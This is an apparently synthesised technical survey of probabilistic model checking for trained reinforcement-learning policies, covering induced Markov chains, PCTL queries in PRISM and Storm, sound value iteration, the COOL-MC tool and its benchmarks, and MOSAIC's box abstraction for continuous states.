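# Probabilistic Model Checking of Trained Reinforcement-Learning Policies

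## Markov models, trained policies and the probability a model checker computes

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to do something its designers care about, such as crash, finish a job or run out of fuel. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a question in a formal language, and a program called a model checker computes the answer. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace the field from 1980s algorithms for randomised computer programs to later applications in network protocols, airbags, pacemakers, satellites and mobile robots.

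When the system is a reinforcement-learning agent, the model combines the trained policy, which chooses the actions, with a description of the environment, which specifies what each action can lead to. The usual question is how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state or a goal.

### Why a high average reward does not settle safety

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, most often a simulator, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network that takes in a list of numbers describing the state and outputs a score or a probability for each action. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. This procedure does not guarantee that the chance of a disaster stays below a stated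 level. A designer can attach a penalty to collisions, but *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) points out that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points a parcel and loses 100 for a collision. A fast route with twelve parcels a shift and a 5% chance of one collision averages 115 points, while a slow route with ten parcels and no collisions averages 100, so training that works as intended will settle on the fast route.

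Test runs can miss rare failures. A policy that fails on average once in a thousand runs has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand test runs without failing. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives such rare failures as a main reason for wanting formal verification.

### A treatment model with four states

The environment model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions. For each state *s* and each action *a* available there, it gives a probability distribution Tr(*s*, *a*) over the next state. This distribution does not depend on earlier states or actions. Labels such as "collision" or "goal" mark the states that a verification question refers to. An MDP used for training also has a reward function, which verification does not have to use.

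*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a very small Markov model, a simplified excerpt from a 717-state model of sepsis treatment in intensive care. A patient starts in state 0, may pass through state 1, and ends in survival (state 2) or death (state 3).

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | state 1 with 0.7, survival with 0.3 |
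| 0 | a1 | state 1 with 0.4, death with 0.6 |
| 1 | a0 | survival with 0.8, death with 0.2 |

Survival and death are absorbing, meaning that a run which enters one of them stays there.

A memoryless policy uses only the current state to choose an action. A deterministic memoryless policy is a function π from states to actions, such as a network that always takes its highest-scoring action. The treatment model allows only two such policies, one that gives a0 in state 0 and one that gives a1, because no other state offers a choice. A stochastic memoryless policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, written π(*a* | *s*), and draws the action from it, as a network does when it samples from its output probabilities.

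Fixing a policy removes every choice from the MDP. What remains is the induced Markov chain, which has states and probabilities and nothing else. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, writes its transition probabilities as

$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\cdot Tr(s,a,s').$$

The formula multiplies each action's probability of leading from *s* to *s′* by the probability that the policy takes that action in *s*, then sums over the actions. If the policy chooses a0 with probability 0.9 and a1 with probability 0.1, the patient moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, to survival with probability 0.27 and to death with probability 0.06. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so the sum has one term.

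The calculation depends on the neural network only through π, which gives the action the network picks in each state or the probability of each action. Because the model checker does not need the network's internal computations, tools such as COOL-MC, which connects trained policies to a model checker, build the chain by querying the network one state at a time.

### Reachability

The unbounded reachability probability of a set of target states *T* is the probability that a run from a given start state ever enters *T*. The bounded version counts only runs that enter *T* within *k* steps. The probability of avoiding *T* is one minus the probability of reaching it, so the same method can compute the probability of reaching a goal or of avoiding danger.

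Write *x*(*s*) for the probability of reaching *T* from state *s* in the induced chain. Then

$$x(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T,\\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } T,\\ \sum_{s'} P^{\pi}(s,s')\cdot x(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last line holds because a run that reaches the target from *s* must first take one step and then reach the target from the state it lands in. Without the middle line, the equations would not have a unique solution. State 3 (death) loops back to itself, so the last line would give *x*(3) = *x*(3), which is true for every number. A search through the model's graph therefore has to find the states that cannot reach the target and set their values to zero beforehand. The equations then have exactly one solution, and for a Markov chain they are linear.

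In the treatment model, with survival as the target, *x*(1) = 0.8. Under a0, *x*(0) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86, and under a1, *x*(0) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. For the policy that chooses a0 with probability 0.9 and a1 with probability 0.1, *x*(0) = 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.806.

This probability resembles a value function in reinforcement learning. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) states that for the two to be equal, the reward must be 1 on entering the goal and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting of later rewards. Discounting is common in training, and it makes the two differ. If each step of delay reduces a reward to nine tenths of its value, the value function gives 0.804 instead of the patient's 0.86 chance of survival.

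### PCTL, PRISM and Storm

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express such questions. A PCTL property states that the probability of a certain kind of run lies above or below a threshold. For example, `P>=0.8 [ F "survival" ]` requires that the patient eventually (F, for "finally") survives with probability at least 0.8. Policy a0 satisfies this property, and a1 violates it. With the until operator U, a run satisfies `A U B` if it reaches a state where B holds, and A holds in every earlier state. A step bound, as in `F<=10`, limits the number of steps a run may take to meet the condition. Writing `P=?` in place of a threshold asks for the probability itself. Strict PCTL does not allow this last form, but model checkers accept it, and the resulting probability can be compared with any threshold.

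The until operator expresses reach-avoid requirements, where the agent must reach a goal without passing through danger. Gross requires a robot to collide with probability at most 0.01 and, with probability at least 0.99, to avoid collision until it reaches the goal. Only the second requirement makes the robot reach the goal. A robot that never moves, in a room where nothing else does, meets the first because its collision probability is 0, but fails the second because its probability of reaching the goal is also 0.

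For the treatment model the answers are these:

| Query | Policy a0 | Policy a1 |
|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "survival" ]` | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| `P=? [ F "death" ]` | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| `P=? [ F<=1 "death" ]` | 0 | 0.6 |
| `P=? [ s!=1 U "survival" ]` | 0.3 | 0 |

The property in the bottom row is survival without ever passing through state 1. The row above it shows that a short step bound can miss risk. With a0, the probability of death is zero within one step but 14% within two.

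Two programs do most of this work. PRISM is the older, and its modelling language has become the de facto standard. A PRISM model lists variables and guarded commands, so that the line

`[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);`

means that in state 0 action a0 is available and leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with 0.3. Storm is an open-source model checker about ten years old. It reads PRISM models, and users can also drive it from Python, which makes it easy to connect to machine-learning code. Kwiatkowska and colleagues count both among the mature general-purpose tools, along with the Modest toolset.

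### One policy or every policy

A model checker can also work on the MDP itself, with no policy fixed, and compute the highest or lowest probability that any policy could attain. The equation changes in one place. Instead of following the policy, it takes the best action in each state:

$$x(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\cdot x(s'),$$

or the worst, with a minimum. The queries are `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?`. For survival in the treatment model they return 0.86 and 0.32, the same numbers as for the two deterministic policies. This is no accident: for unbounded reachability some deterministic memoryless policy always attains the maximum, and another the minimum. Randomising between a0 and a1 can only land in between. Questions with a budget are different. To win a game within twenty rounds, say, the best move may depend on how many rounds are left, so the best policy needs memory.

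Computing the probability of an event under a fixed policy is easy to confuse with computing its maximum over all policies, because both use the same model and nearly the same query. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, using a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. They used Storm to compute a policy that maximises the chance of winning, then fixed that policy and computed the probability that all the cherries are picked before the raven arrives. The probability was 0.7726 under the fixed policy, while the maximum over all policies for the same event was 0.9121.

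The minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies are still useful. If the worst policy is safe enough, then so is any network, however it was trained, and if even the best policy is too dangerous, more training will not help, at least in that model. Most cases fall between these two, as the treatment model does with its range from 0.32 to 0.86, and they require checking the particular policy.

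### How far to trust the digits

Solving the equations by hand is impractical for a model with millions of states, so the usual method is value iteration. It assigns 1 to the target states and 0 to all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After *k* rounds, the values are exactly the probabilities of reaching the target within *k* steps, so a question bounded at *k* steps needs only *k* rounds. In the treatment model under a0, the value for state 0 goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.86 and then stays at 0.86.

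Unbounded questions need a rule for when to stop iterating. The traditional rule, stopping once a round changes no value by more than a small tolerance, is unsound because the changes can be small while the values are still far from correct. This happens when probability reaches the target slowly. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a tiny MDP where the correct answer was 0.75. With a tolerance of one millionth, both returned 0.7248, an error some 25,000 times the tolerance. Interval iteration, the existing remedy, runs a second sequence downwards from 1 and stops when the two sequences nearly meet. It gave a correct answer after roughly 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen's method instead computes upper and lower bounds from the probability that a run is still undecided after *k* steps, and was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

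*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compared the main algorithms on three benchmark sets and found value iteration a sensible default, including its "optimistic" variant, which guesses an upper bound and then checks it. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, also solves the problem. It takes polynomial time in the worst case, while value iteration takes exponential time, but it is often slower on the common benchmarks.

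Sound algorithms can still have faulty implementations. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list programming bugs, unsound shortcuts, floating-point rounding and errors in outside solvers. They have Storm output a certificate with its result, which a much simpler program can check. For example, suppose the claim is that the chance of survival is at most 0.9 from state 0 and at most 0.85 from state 1. Substituting these bounds into the right-hand side of the equation and taking the best action gives 0.8 for state 1 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.895 for state 0. Neither value exceeds its claimed bound, which proves both bounds for every policy without solving the equations. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, generated a verified checker from the proof, and used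 it to certify reference results for the field's standard benchmark set. So "exact", applied to Storm's ordinary output, means exact up to a small numerical error, which can now be checked. These certificates do not show whether the model itself is correct.

### One decision or a whole run

Much of neural network verification addresses a different question, namely what a network outputs over one region of inputs. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and illustrate it with a robot that steers by lidar, a laser distance sensor. With an obstacle straight ahead, the robot must never choose "forward", even if sensor noise shifts each reading a little. A verifier either proves this property for every reading within the noise band or finds a reading that violates it. The tools for step-wise verification are the most mature in the area and need no model of the environment, although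 the problem is NP-hard.

Step-wise checks do not cover what happens after a decision. Suppose one proves that a network gives a0 in state 0 of the treatment model under any small error in the patient's measurements. The proof is useful, but the patient still dies with probability 0.14, because that risk comes from what happens after the decision. Small errors can also add up over a long run, so a policy that is robust at every single step can still end in a collision. A whole-run check detects both problems because it analyses the policy and the environment together. However, it needs the environment's probabilities, and its result is only as accurate as they are.

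### Four ways to get the number

Everything so far has assumed a model small enough to write out state by state. Many trained policies act on positions, speeds and camera images, where the states are too many to list or form a continuum, and researchers disagree about what to give up. Some compute the exact probability, with a guarantee, but only for systems whose induced chain fits in a computer's memory. Others group continuous states into cells and compute a sound bound, a range certain to contain the model's true probability, but this range tends to widen as the horizon grows, sometimes until it is useless. Statistical model checking estimates the probability from many simulated runs, with a stated error and confidence. It works for very large models, but there is some chance that the estimate is wrong, and it needs a great many runs when failures are rare. A fourth approach is to find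 a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state that falls on average at every step and gives a bound on the failure probability without listing the states. Finding this function and proving that it falls everywhere it should can be as hard as the original problem when the function is a neural network. The best choice depends largely on the application. For example, a regulator with a fixed threshold may not accept an estimate that could be wrong, and an engineer whose policy steers by camera may have no finite chain to compute on.

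## Exact computation on the Markov chain a policy induces

In a finite model, a program can build the complete Markov chain a policy induces by querying the network in every state the policy can reach. It queries the network in the initial state, looks up in the model where the chosen action may lead, and repeats this for each new state until none remain. A model checker can then solve the chain. This doesn't require analysing the network's weights, so the network may have any size or architecture. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) present a tool built on this principle. They contrast it with methods that encode the network as an optimisation problem, which limits the architectures a tool can handle, and they stress that COOL-MC takes the trained policy as it is.

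The answer is the true probability for that policy in that model, up to the small numerical error described earlier, provided that every state the policy can reach fits in memory.

### Building the chain one state at a time

Gross writes the procedure out in the sepsis study. It works depth first, which means that it follows one branch to its end before turning to the next:

1. Start with an empty chain and visit the initial state.
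2. If the chain already contains the visited state, or if nothing that happens from there on can change the answer, go back to the previous state.
3. Otherwise add the state to the chain and attach its labels, such as "death".
4. Give the state's features to the network and read off the action.
5. For each state to which this action can lead, copy the probability from the MDP into the chain, then visit that state in the same way.
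6. When no unvisited state remains, pass the chain and the PCTL query to Storm.

In the treatment model, if the network chooses a0 in state 0, the first query adds a transition to state 1 with probability 0.7 and one to survival with probability 0.3. Visiting state 1 adds transitions to survival and death. Every run ends in one of those two states, so the chain is then complete. The procedure never looks up a1's transitions in state 0, so the 0.6 chance of immediate death under a1 does not enter the chain. This leaves out two transitions here, and it can leave out nearly all of the model's transitions when each state has dozens of actions.

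The second step keeps the procedure from looping and omits parts of the model that can no longer affect the answer. For example, if the question is whether a patient ever dies, the step omits everything after the death. Chains for different questions about the same policy can therefore differ in size.

### What a larger network costs

The time to build the chain is roughly

$$T_{\text{build}} \approx \sum_{s \in S^{\pi}} \bigl(t_{\text{query}} + t_{\text{expand}}\cdot n(s)\bigr),$$

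where *S*<sup>π</sup> is the set of states reachable under the policy, *t*<sub>query</sub> is the time the network takes to answer once, *n*(*s*) is the number of possible next states under the chosen action, and *t*<sub>expand</sub> is the time to compute and store one of them. The network appears only in *t*<sub>query</sub>. A deeper or wider network makes each answer slower but leaves the number of queries unchanged, unless it also behaves differently and so reaches other states.

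The small networks in this literature take milliseconds to query. In one benchmark below, COOL-MC built a chain of a million states in 3,106 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per state in total. A network that needed a tenth of a second per query would take 28 hours over the same chain. The method can therefore handle networks of any size, but a very large network would make it slow.

Model checking also works the same way regardless of where the weights came from. In experiments from November 2026, Gross had two large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly as numbers, without gradient descent. COOL-MC checked these networks like any others, and in all 18 runs on three environments the first version attained the optimal probability. A separate test used a stricter requirement about fuel reserves. In one run, a correction step made the network agree with a set of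 optimal actions in 98.4% of the states, but the corrected network violated the requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and after one more round of edits the network met the requirement again.

### COOL-MC and MoGym

COOL-MC connects Storm to OpenAI Gym, a standard programming interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. Its inputs are an MDP written in the PRISM language, a PCTL property and, optionally, a separate Gym simulator for training. On its own, Storm can build a model from a PRISM file by trying every action in every state. COOL-MC gives Storm a callback, a function that Storm runs whenever it reaches a new state. The callback passes the state to the network and returns the network's action, and Storm expands only that action.

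A user without a separate simulator can train the policy in the PRISM model itself. COOL-MC wraps the model as a Gym environment and computes successor states from the PRISM code as they are needed, so the policy can learn in an MDP too large to build in full. The user can also stop training at any point and check the current policy. When there is a separate simulator, COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between it and the PRISM model, and the computed probability holds only for the PRISM model.

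A network may give its highest score to an action that is unavailable in the current state. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The computed probability therefore applies to the network combined with this rule, and it may differ for a deployed system that handles such cases differently.

MoGym, a tool from the same year, builds on the Modest toolset. It reads environments in JANI, an exchange format that several model checkers share, and offers them to learning algorithms through the Gym interface. Gross and colleagues say the main difference is that COOL-MC also supports permissive policies and feature remapping, two ways of altering a policy before checking it. It matters more here that MoGym relies on simulation. Both tools use the trained network to resolve the choices in the model, but MoGym then simulates runs and returns an estimate with a stated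 error and confidence. It never stores the chain, so it needs very little memory. Its estimate can slightly exceed the best probability that any policy could attain, which a correct exact computation cannot do beyond its numerical error.

### The 2022 benchmarks

Gross and colleagues tested COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the size of each MDP and of the chain its trained policy induced.

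| Environment | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Build time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 s | falls into the water: 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.8 s | runs out of fuel: 0 |
| Stock Market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 s | loss: 0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 s | game ends within 15 steps: 0 |
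| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 s | game ends within 15 steps: 0.23 |
| Collision 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 471 steps to a collision |
| Collision 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 546 steps to a collision |
| Collision 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

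In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice to fetch a frisbee. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise sideways. Gross and colleagues trained a network for 100,000 episodes in the Gym version and checked it using a PRISM model of the same lake. The model checker gives a value for every state, so they could see where the agent was at risk. The agent always reaches one particular square safely, but if it then slips to the right, its chance of reaching the frisbee drops to 0.76.

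An 18% chance of falling in is due to the slippery ice, not poor training. Solving the equations for the standard four-by-four map shows that no policy reaches the frisbee with a probability above 14/17, or about 0.82. A policy can fall in less often only by giving up on reaching the frisbee, for example by pressing "up" forever along the top edge. A single probability is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the best policy could achieve.

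The collision benchmark is the main evidence that the method can succeed where checking the whole MDP fails. An agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On the 10×10 grid, the full MDP has 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. The policy's induced chain has 29.3 million transitions. COOL-MC built it in 3,106 seconds, and Storm then solved it in 226 seconds.

The result in this case is a number of steps. Write *e*(*s*) for the expected number of steps to a collision from state *s*, with *e*(*s*) = 0 once a collision has happened. Then

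$$e(s) = 1 + \sum_{s'} P^{\pi}(s,s')\cdot e(s'),$$

which the model checker solves much as it solves the equations for reachability. That the expected number is finite means that this policy collides sooner or later with probability 1. The unbounded collision probability would have said nothing useful about how good the policy is, whereas an average of 471 steps does.

Despite the success on this benchmark, the chain still has 93% as many states as the MDP. Its million states are exactly the number of ways to place three objects on a hundred squares (100 × 100 × 100), so the trained policy rules out no arrangement. The memory saving comes from leaving out the transitions of actions the policy does not take, which are about three quarters of the total. In James Bond, the chain similarly has 93% of the states and 35% of the transitions. In Taxi and Stock Market, the policy keeps to a small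 part of the model, so the chain has at most 3% of the states.

On the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC still built the chain, in just under two hours, but the check failed. That grid has 44% more squares than the 10×10 grid but three times as many states. The 10×10 and 11×11 grids were the only sizes at which the full MDP was too large but the chain was not. More memory would raise both limits but would not slow the growth in states. A third obstacle on the 10×10 grid would multiply the million arrangements by a hundred. At its 2022 speed, COOL-MC would need about three and a half days to build that chain, if memory did not run out first.

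### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce stochastic policies. For these, the 2022 version of COOL-MC followed only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced this with an exact construction. It expands every action that has positive probability under the policy and combines the transitions using the weighted sum from the previous section.

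For the treatment policy that chooses a0 nine times in ten, this gives the survival probability of 0.806 calculated earlier. The shortcut would have followed only a0 and returned 0.86, understating the risk of death as 14% instead of 19.4%.

Gross and Spieker compared the two methods. They also checked the full MDP without a policy, which gives the highest probability that any policy could attain.

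| Question | Most probable action only | All actions of the policy | Full MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

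In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the shortcut gives the opposite of the right answer, probably because the question has no time limit. If the policy takes a dangerous action with a probability of one in ten thousand at each step, the chance of a collision within the first hundred steps is about 1%, but a collision is certain eventually if the game never ends. A policy that always took its most probable action would never collide. Both results are correct, but for different policies. Engineers often train a network with random choices and deploy it without them, so they have to check the version that will run.

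For stochastic policies, the exact construction loses much of the advantage of following the policy. A softmax network gives every action a nonzero probability, so the method has to expand them all. In every row of the table, the chain for the stochastic policy has as many states as the full MDP. It has fewer transitions (892,165 against 1,529,185 in Avoidance), which saves some memory. Storm built and checked the full Avoidance MDP in two seconds, while the chain took 22 minutes because the method had to query the network. However, checking the full MDP gives only the worst case over all policies.

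Gross later used the same weighted chain to check noisy quantum policies.

### Bridges, platelets and sepsis

Three case studies from 2026 applied COOL-MC to decisions outside games and grids. In all three, the full MDP was small enough for Storm to solve, so the trained policy could be compared with the best possible policy.

In *COOL-MC*, a case study named after the tool, Gross (2026) considers three bridges that share a maintenance budget. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and all three start at 7 or better. Every year the policy decides for each bridge whether to do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace it. The budget of 10 units has to last four years, and one replacement costs 4. Gross trained the policy, a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, for 10,000 episodes. Under this policy, the probability that any bridge fails within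 twenty years is 3.55%, which took 51 seconds to compute.

The best possible policy has a failure probability of zero, because an untreated bridge in this model loses at most one condition level a year, which leaves time to repair it. Gross describes 3.5% as slightly above the minimum, but it means that about one network in 28 would lose a bridge in twenty years, whereas the best policy would lose none. The gap arises partly because the policy is rewarded for each year in which all three bridges stand, minus the cost of the work, so cheaper maintenance can make up for a small risk of collapse. Most of the deterioration rates are artificial, so the figures can't be applied to real bridges.

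The chain for this question has 27,856 states. The probability that any bridge ever becomes "poor" is 36%, and the chain for that question has only 5,174 states because chain construction stops as soon as a bridge does. The fallback rule for unavailable actions could also matter here. If the network picks a combination of actions that exceeds the budget, the simulator takes the first affordable combination in the list, which is to do nothing on any bridge. This seems not to have happened in this study, since no reachable state is labeled with doing nothing on all three bridges.

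*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a companion study, examines a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire after about five days. Ordering too many wastes donations, and ordering too few can leave patients without treatment. The trained policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps, or 100 days, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for the best policy. PCTL can also express how a shortage occurs. The probability that the stock runs out without first falling below five units is 1.5%, so an alarm set at that level would give no warning of about half the shortages.

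| Question | MDP states | Chain states | MDP transitions | Chain transitions | Trained policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges: failure within 20 years | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 | 3.55% | 0% |
| Platelets: out of stock within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 | 2.9% | 0.00000003% |
| Sepsis: death | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 | 12.49% | 12.49% |

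In the platelet study, the chain contains only 0.3% of the possible states, because the policy keeps the stock within a narrow range and never places seven of the possible orders. In the sepsis study, the chain has as many states as the MDP, because the model starts by drawing a patient at random from those admitted, and any condition can follow. The trained policy there matches the optimum, but it had an unusual advantage because Gross first trained it to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed, and then replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

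In these studies the model checker can supply a better policy than the trained one, but Gross gives two reasons to check a trained policy anyway. The first, from the sepsis study, is that Storm's policy is a table of state numbers and gives no action for a patient who is not in the model, while a network works from the patient's measurements and may generalise. This is a good reason to train a network, though the computed probability does not cover those new patients either. The second is that larger MDPs do not fit in memory, while the chain may still fit. The collision benchmark supports this, but the 2026 studies add little evidence because their largest chain has fewer than 28,000 states, compared with 1.77 million for the 11×11 grid in 2022.

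Exact computation is more useful in these studies for very small probabilities. A few hundred simulated runs would have been enough to detect the bridge policy's 3.55% chance of failure. But the same policy uses up its entire budget with probability 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, or about once in 850,000 runs, and a simulation would need millions of runs to measure that accurately. COOL-MC computed it in less than a minute. There is also no doubt about when to stop value iteration, because the bridge model ends after twenty years and the values are final after about twenty rounds.

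### What the method cannot handle

The procedure needs a finite set of states and a finite set of actions, and many control problems have neither. The sepsis model replaces a patient's 47 measurements, most of them continuous, with one of 716 typical conditions obtained by grouping patient records, and it reduces the two treatments to five dose levels each. The survival probability is exact for this simplified model, but the model checker cannot measure how much the grouping distorts it. The benchmarks simplify Atari games in a similar way. The PRISM version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, has fewer pixels than the original and keeps the chicken in the middle column.

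The fifth step of the procedure needs the probability of every possible next state. Most simulators produce only one next state at a time, so someone has to specify the probabilities separately. Gross invented most of them for the bridges, and those for sepsis come from hospital records from 2001 to 2012.

The policy also has to be memoryless. A network that uses earlier observations may act differently on different visits to the same state, so querying it once per state does not determine its behaviour. Adding the relevant history to the state solves this but makes the model larger. If a sepsis policy also depended on which of the 25 treatments the patient had received last, the model could need up to 25 times as many states.

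For policies trained in large or continuous environments, Gross suggests writing a small PRISM model that keeps the essential structure and using it to look for faults. A fault found there, such as neglecting one of the bridges, lies in the network, so it may well appear in the full environment too. The small model's failure probability does not carry over, because the probability in the full environment also depends on states and transitions that the small model leaves out.

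## Upper bounds for continuous states by grouping them into cells

The angle of a pendulum and the altitude of an aircraft vary continuously, so no program can query a policy in every state it might reach. The sepsis model avoids this problem by grouping similar patients, which introduces an unknown error. Abstraction also groups states, but it keeps every behaviour that any state in a group could show and assumes the worst case. This gives an upper bound on the model's failure probability, though the bound may be much higher than the true value.

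A single starting state often needs no abstraction. If every step has two possible outcomes, a run of seven steps can unfold in only 2⁷ = 128 ways, and the exact method can list them all. But designers usually want a guarantee for a range of starting states, such as every angle between −5 and 5 degrees. Checking a thousand of these angles leaves the angles in between unchecked, so a program has to compute how the policy and the environment act on whole sets of states at once. The two main methods below do this for deterministic policies.

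### Faults and boxes in MOSAIC

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the MOSAIC algorithm for controllers whose commands are not always carried out correctly. The environment is a known deterministic function *E*, where *E*(*s*, *a*) is the state one step after action *a* in state *s*. All the randomness comes from a fault model *f*, which gives, for each commanded action, the probability of each sequence of actions that may actually happen. An action that fails with probability *p* becomes the empty sequence with that probability, which leaves the state unchanged. This fits a robot on a grid better than a swinging pendulum. A "sticky" action happens twice with probability *p*, so it leads from *s* to *E*(*E*(*s*, *a*), *a*) with probability *p* and to *E*(*s*, *a*) otherwise.

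MOSAIC groups states into boxes. A box gives a range for each variable, for example an angle from 2 to 3 degrees and a speed from 0 to 1 degree per second. The algorithm starts with boxes that cover all initial states and treats each box as follows:

1. Split the box into pieces in which the network always picks the same action.
2. For each piece and each action sequence the fault model allows, compute a new box that contains every state in which the piece could end up.
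3. Add the new boxes to an MDP, with the probabilities from the fault model.
4. Continue from the new boxes until the time limit. If a box contains even one failure state, count the whole box as failed and stop there.

The first step requires looking inside the network, because querying it at single points can't show what it does everywhere in a box. MOSAIC adds a layer whose output is negative exactly when the network picks a given action, then computes lower and upper limits on that output over the box. If both limits are negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If both are positive, it never picks the action there. If zero lies between them, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

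The choices in the resulting MDP represent uncertainty about which piece of the box contains the true state, rather than decisions of the policy. Taking the maximum over all choices means assuming the worst piece at every step.

Suppose a cart on a track moves 2 metres per step and fails at the 8.5-metre mark or beyond. The network picks "right" before the 5-metre mark and "left" from there on. With probability 0.2, an action is sticky and moves the cart 4 metres instead. The box from 4 to 6 metres splits into two pieces at the 5-metre mark. From the left piece, the cart lands between 6 and 7 metres with probability 0.8 and between 8 and 9 metres with probability 0.2. The whole range from 8 to 9 counts as failed because it contains failure states, so the left piece has a one-step failure probability of 0.2. From the right piece, the cart moves left and the probability is 0. The bound for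 the whole box is the larger value, 0.2. This is exact for a cart that starts at 4.8 metres, but a cart that starts at 4.2 metres reaches 8.2 at most and cannot fail in this step. Splitting the box again at 4.5 metres would give the part below that mark a bound of 0. MOSAIC refines its results this way, splitting initial boxes whose bound is too high and rebuilding the part of the MDP that starts from them.

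### Why the maximum is a bound

Bacci and Parker's theorem states that *p*ₖ(*s*) ≤ *V*ₖ(*b*) for every state *s* in box *b*, where *p*ₖ(*s*) is the true probability of failing within *k* steps from *s*, and *V*ₖ(*b*) is the maximum probability of failing within *k* steps from *b* in the MDP. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

With no steps left, *p*₀(*s*) is 1 if *s* is a failure state and 0 otherwise. If *s* is a failure state, its box counts as failed, so *V*₀(*b*) is 1 as well. Now assume the claim for *k* − 1 steps. If *b* counts as failed, its value is 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise *s* lies in some piece *b*ⱼ, and the network picks the same action *a* throughout that piece. Each action sequence *w* has the same probability in the MDP as in the real system. The new box *Ê*(*b*ⱼ, *w*) contains the real next state *E*(*s*, *w*), because step 2 built it to do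 so. Hence

$$p_k(s)=\sum_w f(a)(w)\,p_{k-1}(E(s,w))\;\le\;\sum_w f(a)(w)\,V_{k-1}(\hat E(b_j,w))\;\le\;V_k(b).$$

The first inequality follows from applying the assumption to each next state. The second holds because *V*ₖ(*b*) is the maximum over all pieces, including *b*ⱼ.

The argument doesn't require boxes or faults. An abstraction gives a sound upper bound whenever it counts every failure state as failed and has, for each real step, a choice with the same probabilities whose successor sets contain the real successors. Extra choices and larger sets can only raise the bound. A bound of 0.3 may therefore come from a dangerous policy or from coarse boxes, and MOSAIC computes no lower bound that would help distinguish the two.

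### Seven steps of pendulum and cartpole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems. In one, the controller pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright, and the state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. In the other, a cart balances a pole, and the state has four variables. For each problem, they trained a network with three layers of 64 neurons, and each action was sticky with probability 0.2.

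| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Time limit | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Boxes in the MDP | up to about 160,000 (225,000 after refinement) | up to about 75,000 |
| Run time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

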